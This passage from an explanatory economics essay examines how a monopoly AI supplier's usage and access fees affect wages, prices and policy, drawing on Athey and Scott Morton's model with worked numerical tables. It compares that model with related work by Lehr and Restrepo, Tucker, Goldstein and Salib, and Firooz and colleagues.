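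Athey and Scott Morton show that these switches can occur, but they do not calculate the wages. Suppose the country has equal numbers of skilled and unskilled workers, and world prices give both groups a wage of 1 before AI arrives. Once AI is cheap enough to use, the country specialises in the AI-using good and imports the other. Wages then adjust, firms use two techniques at the same time, and they start using the third technique at about 0.286 instead of 0.276.

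| AI price | Techniques in use | Skilled wage | Unskilled wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.300 | 1 and 2 | 1.023 | 0.992 |
| 0.286 | 1 and 2 | 1.033 | 0.989 |
| 0.285 | 2 and 3 | 1.031 | 0.995 |
| 0.280 | 2 and 3 | 1.016 | 1.039 |

Double harm occurs at a price of 0.285, where unskilled workers earn less than they did before AI and an increase to 0.286 would lower their pay further. But in this example it occurs only between about 0.2845 and 0.2857, and the loss is never much more than 1%. At 0.280, unskilled workers are better off than they were without AI. Other techniques or world prices would give different numbers.

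### Double harm in the main model

In the main model, which has an office sector and a care sector, each office firm either adopts AI or does not, and a firm that adopts it employs no unskilled workers. A slightly higher fee brings none of those jobs back, as long as every firm still finds AI worth using. The model does not depend on firms switching back and forth between techniques.

Whether AI hurts displaced workers depends on how much prices fall. Suppose crowding in the care sector cuts the unskilled wage by 5%, while the price of care stays the same. If AI makes office products 20% cheaper with no loss of variety, the cost of living falls by about 11%, and unskilled workers can buy about 6% more than before. If the effective price of office products falls by only 6%, as in the example with the access fee, the cost of living falls by about 3%, and unskilled workers can buy about 2% less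 than before.

The second harm is also conditional, because a higher usage fee raises the unskilled wage in money terms. When AI costs more, office firms produce less and let some skilled workers go. Those workers move into care, where they make their unskilled colleagues more productive. The real wage of unskilled workers falls only if prices rise by more than their pay. For example, if the effective price of office products rises by 10%, the cost of living rises by about 5%. Unskilled workers would then lose if their pay rose by 2% and gain slightly if it rose by 6%.

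Which of these happens depends largely on the kind of work the care sector offers. If skilled and unskilled workers can easily do each other's jobs, the newcomers barely affect the unskilled wage, and both groups lose from the higher prices. If every nurse needs two assistants, extra nurses make assistants scarce and can raise the assistants' pay enough to outweigh the price rise. Skilled workers lose in either case because their money wage falls while prices rise.

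Athey and Scott Morton write that unskilled real wages "typically" fall when the usage fee rises. Their appendix proves this only under certain conditions, and they offer no data on how often those conditions hold. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe double harm as a scenario in which workers in AI-importing countries face both displacement and reduced purchasing power. Nobody has yet shown that any country is in this position.

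### Does expensive AI protect workers?

Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, come to nearly the opposite conclusion about workers. They also study a company with a monopoly on an AI that can replace human labour. But they assume that the AI's output is indistinguishable from a worker's, so both must sell at the same price. If the AI company charges more, the workers who compete with it can too.

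In the main example, AI can do a job for half of what a worker used to earn. If the AI company sold its service at cost, a worker who had earned $100 would earn $50. A profit-maximizing monopolist would at first charge about 32% more than its cost, and the worker would earn about $66. The monopolist's higher price limits the worker's loss, but its customers pay more.

Lehr and Restrepo still think that AI companies with a lot of market power should charge less. They apply the model to 525 American occupations and find that in every one, the gains from cheaper AI far outweigh the concern for people on low incomes. Part of the reason is that low-paid workers do not always live in poor households. The average cashier lives in a household at the 42nd percentile of income, so keeping AI expensive to protect cashiers would be a poorly targeted way to help the poor. Restrepo advises Anthropic on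 economics, but the recommendation would reduce the profits of powerful AI companies.

In both papers, cheaper AI would usually be better for the economy as a whole. But the workers whom AI replaces would have good reason to oppose a price cut in Lehr and Restrepo's model, whereas in Athey and Scott Morton's they might well be among its main supporters.

The disagreement stems from different assumptions about whether workers displaced by AI get work back when AI becomes more expensive. Lehr and Restrepo assume they do, because a customer can replace each unit of AI output with an equivalent unit of human work. Athey and Scott Morton assume they don't, at least while firms keep using AI.

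Each assumption seems right for some jobs. A magazine that buys illustrations one at a time can quickly go back to human illustrators if AI becomes too expensive. An insurer that has closed its claims department and rebuilt its systems around AI is unlikely to hire everyone back if its AI bill rises by 10%. The protection that Lehr and Restrepo describe also fades as workers leave the exposed occupation. They assume that 4% leave each year, so after 17 years a high AI price would protect only about half as many people.

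Athey and Scott Morton's assumption also holds only up to a certain price. If AI became expensive enough, even the insurer would stop using it and start hiring again. A monopolist would want to keep its fees just below that level, so that it collects as much as it can and the old jobs still do not return.

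## How an AI monopolist sets its fees, and what policy can do

The adoption frontier is the set of highest combinations of usage and access fees at which every office firm still chooses AI. Athey and Scott Morton find it by asking what one firm would gain by going back to human labour while all its rivals kept using AI. The firm would escape both fees. It would also find labour cheaper than before, because its rivals have laid off their unskilled workers. Against this, each unit would usually cost more to make. Firms stay with AI as long as

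usage fee ≤ m × (F / (F + f))^(1/(s−1)) − k.

Here m is the cost of making a unit without AI at current wages, and k is the cost of the skilled labour that a firm still needs when it uses AI. As before, F is the domestic licence fee, f is the access fee, and s measures how easily one office product can replace another.

Suppose that before AI a unit cost 1 to make, with 0.40 going to skilled workers and 0.60 to unskilled workers. Rivals then adopt AI, the displaced workers crowd into care work, and the unskilled wage falls by about 8%. Going back to human labour would now cost 0.95 a unit, so m = 0.95. Let k = 0.40, s = 3 and F = 1. Wages stay fixed from here on.

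With no access fee, the monopolist can charge a usage fee of at most 0.55, which is what the unskilled labour would cost at its new, lower wage. A unit made with AI then costs 0.95, so office products become only 5% cheaper, and that saving comes entirely out of unskilled workers' pay. If households spend half their income on office products, unskilled workers can buy about 6% less than before AI.

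An access fee of 0.25 lowers the highest usage fee the monopolist can charge to about 0.45. In the model, firms enter the market until each earns just enough above its unit costs to pay its fixed fees, which now total 1.25. A unit costs 0.85 to make with AI and 0.95 with labour. A firm that went back to labour would have to charge more and would sell less, so it would earn only about 1.00 above its unit costs. But it would owe only the licence fee of 1.00, so it does equally well either way. If the access fee or the usage fee were any higher, it would give up AI.

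### Why capping one fee does not work

The table compares three points on the frontier. The effective price again allows for lost variety, and it holds national income fixed.

| Access fee | Highest usage fee | Unit cost with AI | Effective price (no AI = 1) | AI company's revenue per $100 of national income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.95 | $19.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.95 | $21.00 |
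| 1 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.95 | $21.80 |

The effective price is the same in every row, and Athey and Scott Morton's equations imply that it is the same all along the frontier. The loss of variety cancels out whatever buyers save from a lower usage fee.

If a government caps the usage fee at 0.27 and bans access fees, office products become about a third cheaper, and the AI company's revenue falls to about $13.50 per $100 of national income. If the government caps only the usage fee, the company can raise its access fee to 1, which puts the effective price back at 0.95. The company then collects $21.80, close to the frontier's maximum of about $21.90. Banning only the access fee would cost the company more than capping only the usage fee, but it could still raise its usage fee to 0.55, and buyers would again gain nothing.

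In the full model, wages and income would change along with the fees, so the exact amounts would differ, but the reason for regulating both fees would be the same.

### When a monopolist charges the maximum

Athey and Scott Morton write that a monopolist "typically" prices on the frontier, but they prove this only under certain conditions. A higher usage fee gives the AI company a larger share of what each office product costs to make, but it also makes the country poorer, so households buy less. The company will raise the fee to the frontier if its profit is still rising at that point.

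This is bound to happen if skilled and unskilled care workers can do each other's jobs easily enough, because higher fees then reduce national income very little. It is also more likely if office firms have small markups and skilled labour makes up much of their costs. The company may stop short if care work needs the two groups in fixed proportions, or if households spend most of their income on office products, because high fees would then damage its own market more. Even below the frontier, a cap on one fee can make it worthwhile for the company to raise the other, though perhaps not by enough to cancel the cap's benefit.

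The harm from access fees is more surprising, because textbook pricing theory often treats them as harmless. If 100 firms each make $10 of profit by using a program, its seller can charge each $8 for access, and all 100 will keep producing as much as before. The fee only moves profit from the firms to the seller. The usual advice to a monopolist is therefore to keep the usage fee low and collect its profit through the access fee.

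That reasoning takes the number of firms as given. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, competition has already removed any spare profit, so the fee drives some firms out. If national income is fixed, an access fee equal to the licence fee halves the number of firms.

It is unclear whether AI companies will use access fees in this way. According to the Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge software developers a price per token (a small piece of text), with no subscription fee or volume discount. The school interprets this as a sign that the companies are putting growth ahead of short-term profit. Access fees could come later, once customers depend on the product. But a monopolist can take nearly as much with a usage fee alone (first row of the table).

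### What governments could do

Athey and Scott Morton want governments to lower AI prices, through competition or by regulating both fees, and to help displaced workers find productive jobs.

Competition changes the frontier by giving firms an alternative besides going back to human labour. Suppose anyone can run an open model that does the same work for 0.10 a unit in computing costs. Switching to it would bring a firm's unit cost to 0.50, so the monopolist could charge no more than 0.10 for an equally good model, instead of 0.55. If its own model also saved 0.05 of skilled labour per unit, the monopolist could charge up to 0.15. Merger control and interoperability rules help in the same way if they keep such alternatives available to customers.

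Even if the world market is competitive, a small country may have only one AI supplier, because not every company will pay to adapt and distribute its product there. Athey and Scott Morton see a possible role for industrial policy in such countries.

Regulating fees directly seems harder in practice than in the model, which has one AI product of fixed quality. A real regulator would have to set prices for products that change every few months. The supplier could add a third charge, such as a compulsory support contract, or decide that a small country is not worth serving. Fee regulation seems better suited to a supplier that has no serious rival and is unlikely to get one soon.

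A country can also bargain, and Athey and Scott Morton mention control over access to data or to the financial system as possible leverage. They warn that this leverage may weaken once local firms lose the skills and suppliers they would need to work without the foreign product. In the example, if returning to human labour cost 1.20 a unit instead of 0.95, the highest usage fee would rise from 0.55 to 0.80.

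Athey has also warned about depending on others for AI. "If somebody somewhere else has a kill switch for your economy, that's bad," she told a Stanford forum in November 2025, according to SIEPR's *Cutting through the AI noise*. She was then advising the World Bank on AI in developing countries. Many of their governments must choose between spending scarce money on their own AI and giving a foreign company uncomfortable control over public services. Keeping a second supplier, or some staff who can still do the work by hand, would provide some insurance against a cutoff but would cost money every year.

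The paper proposes helping displaced workers through training, more public spending on services such as teaching and nursing, and subsidies or AI tools that make people more productive in those jobs. But if these measures succeed in raising unskilled wages, they also make human labour a more expensive alternative to AI, which lets the monopolist charge more.

If the unskilled wage in the example fully recovered, m would return to 1 and the highest usage fee would rise from 0.55 to 0.60. Unskilled workers would still be about 6% better off, since their pay would rise by 9% and the cost of living by less than 3%. Everybody else would pay more for office products, and the extra money would go to the AI company. This is a good argument for helping workers and restraining fees at the same time.

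### Athey's public statements about jobs

Athey was already worried about displaced workers when she testified to the House Budget Committee in September 2020. Businesses might find that a worker and a machine cost the same, she said, and "if they're indifferent, they'll go with the machine". In her later model, firms on the frontier are similarly indifferent. They gain nothing from using AI but use it anyway, which harms workers who have no say in the decision.

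In 2020 Athey proposed that universities and government invest in AI that helps people do their jobs instead of replacing them. According to Stanford HAI, she told the committee that the United States had not done a great job of helping displaced workers, and that the number of bank-teller jobs had fallen by 26% in a decade. She was working with Rhode Island's government on better data about which training programmes help which people, the kind of question she developed her statistical methods to answer.

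Her more recent statements are calmer than one might expect from the model, and much calmer than her January 2025 warning about riots. In a December 2025 interview with Business Standard, *Job transition with AI will not be as dramatic as feared*, she said that the uses of AI that change an economy most are expensive to adopt and so spread slowly. She expected the transition to be bad for "very specific groups, like entry-level workers or call centres". She explained that employers find it easiest to stop hiring beginners because they do not yet know what they want beginners to do.

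On a panel at Stanford in 2026, she again stressed that organisations change slowly, though she also said that students choosing careers were very afraid. She was hopeful about developing countries, where 50% to 70% of people, depending on the country, work in one-person or family businesses. AI could make these people more productive, and they have no employer who could replace them with it.

The slow pace Athey expects is compatible with the model, which compares an economy before and after AI without specifying how long the change takes. Her warning about riots applied only if enforcement failed, so it was not a forecast.

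Her interview and her paper are harder to reconcile on the number of people affected. In the model, AI displaces every unskilled worker in a large sector, and wages fall because those workers move into care. If AI displaces only call-centre staff and some beginners, the fall in other people's wages could be very small. Many of those beginners are also graduates, whereas the model's displaced workers are unskilled. The interview therefore supports a narrower worry than the paper does, at least for the next few years. Countries that export call-centre work are an exception, because a "specific group" may be a large part of the economy there.

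The family businesses face a different problem. An access fee that a bank would hardly notice could keep the owner of a market stall from using AI at all, though she cannot lose her job to her own software.

### Does the outcome depend on how AI companies make money?

Catherine Tucker, an MIT economist who has studied online advertising for many years, responded to the paper in the same conference volume with *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare"* (2025). That October, on the Technology Policy Institute podcast *Monetizing AI* (2025), she described her conference piece without naming Athey or Scott Morton. She said economists feared a "double whammy" in which workers lose their jobs and a monopolist takes the gains from AI. She thought this fear seemed to rest on the idea that everyone would pay a monthly subscription whose price could rise without limit.

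Tucker's main example was the web browser of the late 1990s, which had a menu of "channels". People worried that Microsoft would charge companies such as Disney large sums for a good position on it. That would have raised the fixed cost of publishing online and left fewer publishers, much as an access fee does in Athey and Scott Morton's model. The channels soon disappeared. Advertising paid for much of the web instead, and in Tucker's view publishing online became easier.

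The example is a useful warning against basing policy on one guess about prices. But Athey and Scott Morton are writing about AI that businesses buy as an input, and advertising is unlikely to pay for an insurer's claims system. Tucker said that nobody had yet worked out how to fund generative AI with advertising. She also said that if firms bought most AI services, the outcome would depend on competition among AI suppliers and among the firms that buy from them. Athey seems to agree with her on that point. Tucker's objection applies more to consumer chatbots, which the paper does not model.

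### Could some market power be good?

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) make a broader case against intervention. Goldstein is a philosopher and Salib a law professor, and both have ties to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. They argue that building the best model is very expensive but that others can match it cheaply about six months later. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better model for just over $5 million, although that figure leaves out earlier research. A leading company can therefore charge monopoly prices only for tasks that free models cannot yet do.

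Goldstein and Salib also doubt that user data will protect the leaders, because companies now improve their models largely by training them on problems with checkable answers. Even if a company gained some market power, Goldstein and Salib would not intervene for now, because the hope of temporary monopoly profits encourages innovation, as it does with patents. They think price controls would be especially harmful.

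If they are right about imitation, fees will stay far below the adoption frontier, as in the example with the open model. Their essay does not settle the matter, because it deliberately leaves out chips, cloud computing and companies that own several layers of the AI stack, where Athey expects much of the trouble. For example, a free model does little for a start-up whose assistant cannot access a phone's calendar.

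Athey and Scott Morton accept that if monopoly profits are the main reward for investing in the most advanced AI, restricting them too aggressively could weaken the incentive to invest. But they add that high fixed fees hold back innovation, because fewer firms build new products with AI.

How much a fee cap would reduce innovation depends partly on who imposes it. A country with 1% of the world market could halve the profits an AI company earns there and reduce its worldwide profits by only half a percent. If every country did the same, the company's worldwide profits would fall by half. Small countries therefore have a reason to cap fees and let others pay for the research. The effect on innovation also depends on the source of the profits, because profit from a better model rewards invention in a way that profit from blocking a rival's access to customers does not.

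### Will AI make other industries more competitive?

In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, a draft paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) reach a more hopeful result about the firms that use AI. In their model, adopting AI has a fixed cost, so large firms adopt it first and take customers from small ones. As AI becomes cheaper, smaller firms adopt it too and win some of those customers back. Concentration, the share of sales going to the largest firms, starts to fall once about 15% of firms use AI. Firooz and colleagues put the current American figure at about 18%.

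Their data fit this story fairly well. From 2010 to 2018, American industries where job advertisements increasingly listed AI skills also became more concentrated. From 2019 to 2025 that relationship almost disappeared, but markups continued to rise faster in industries that were adopting more AI. In the model, markups keep rising when greater supply makes AI cheaper, because firms keep part of the saving. Lower concentration among firms that use AI may therefore help their customers less than one would hope.

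The finding does not contradict Athey and Scott Morton, because Firooz and colleagues assume that new AI suppliers can enter the market. A monopolist's access fee would add to the fixed cost that keeps small firms from adopting AI, which would work against the fall in concentration.

The difference between the two models matters most for subsidies. Firooz and colleagues calculate that a subsidy of about 3% of revenue for firms that use AI would maximise welfare. If a monopoly supplier is already on the adoption frontier, it could take much of that money. In the earlier example with no access fee, if the government paid firms 0.05 for each unit they made with AI, the monopolist could raise its usage fee from 0.55 to 0.60 and take the entire subsidy.
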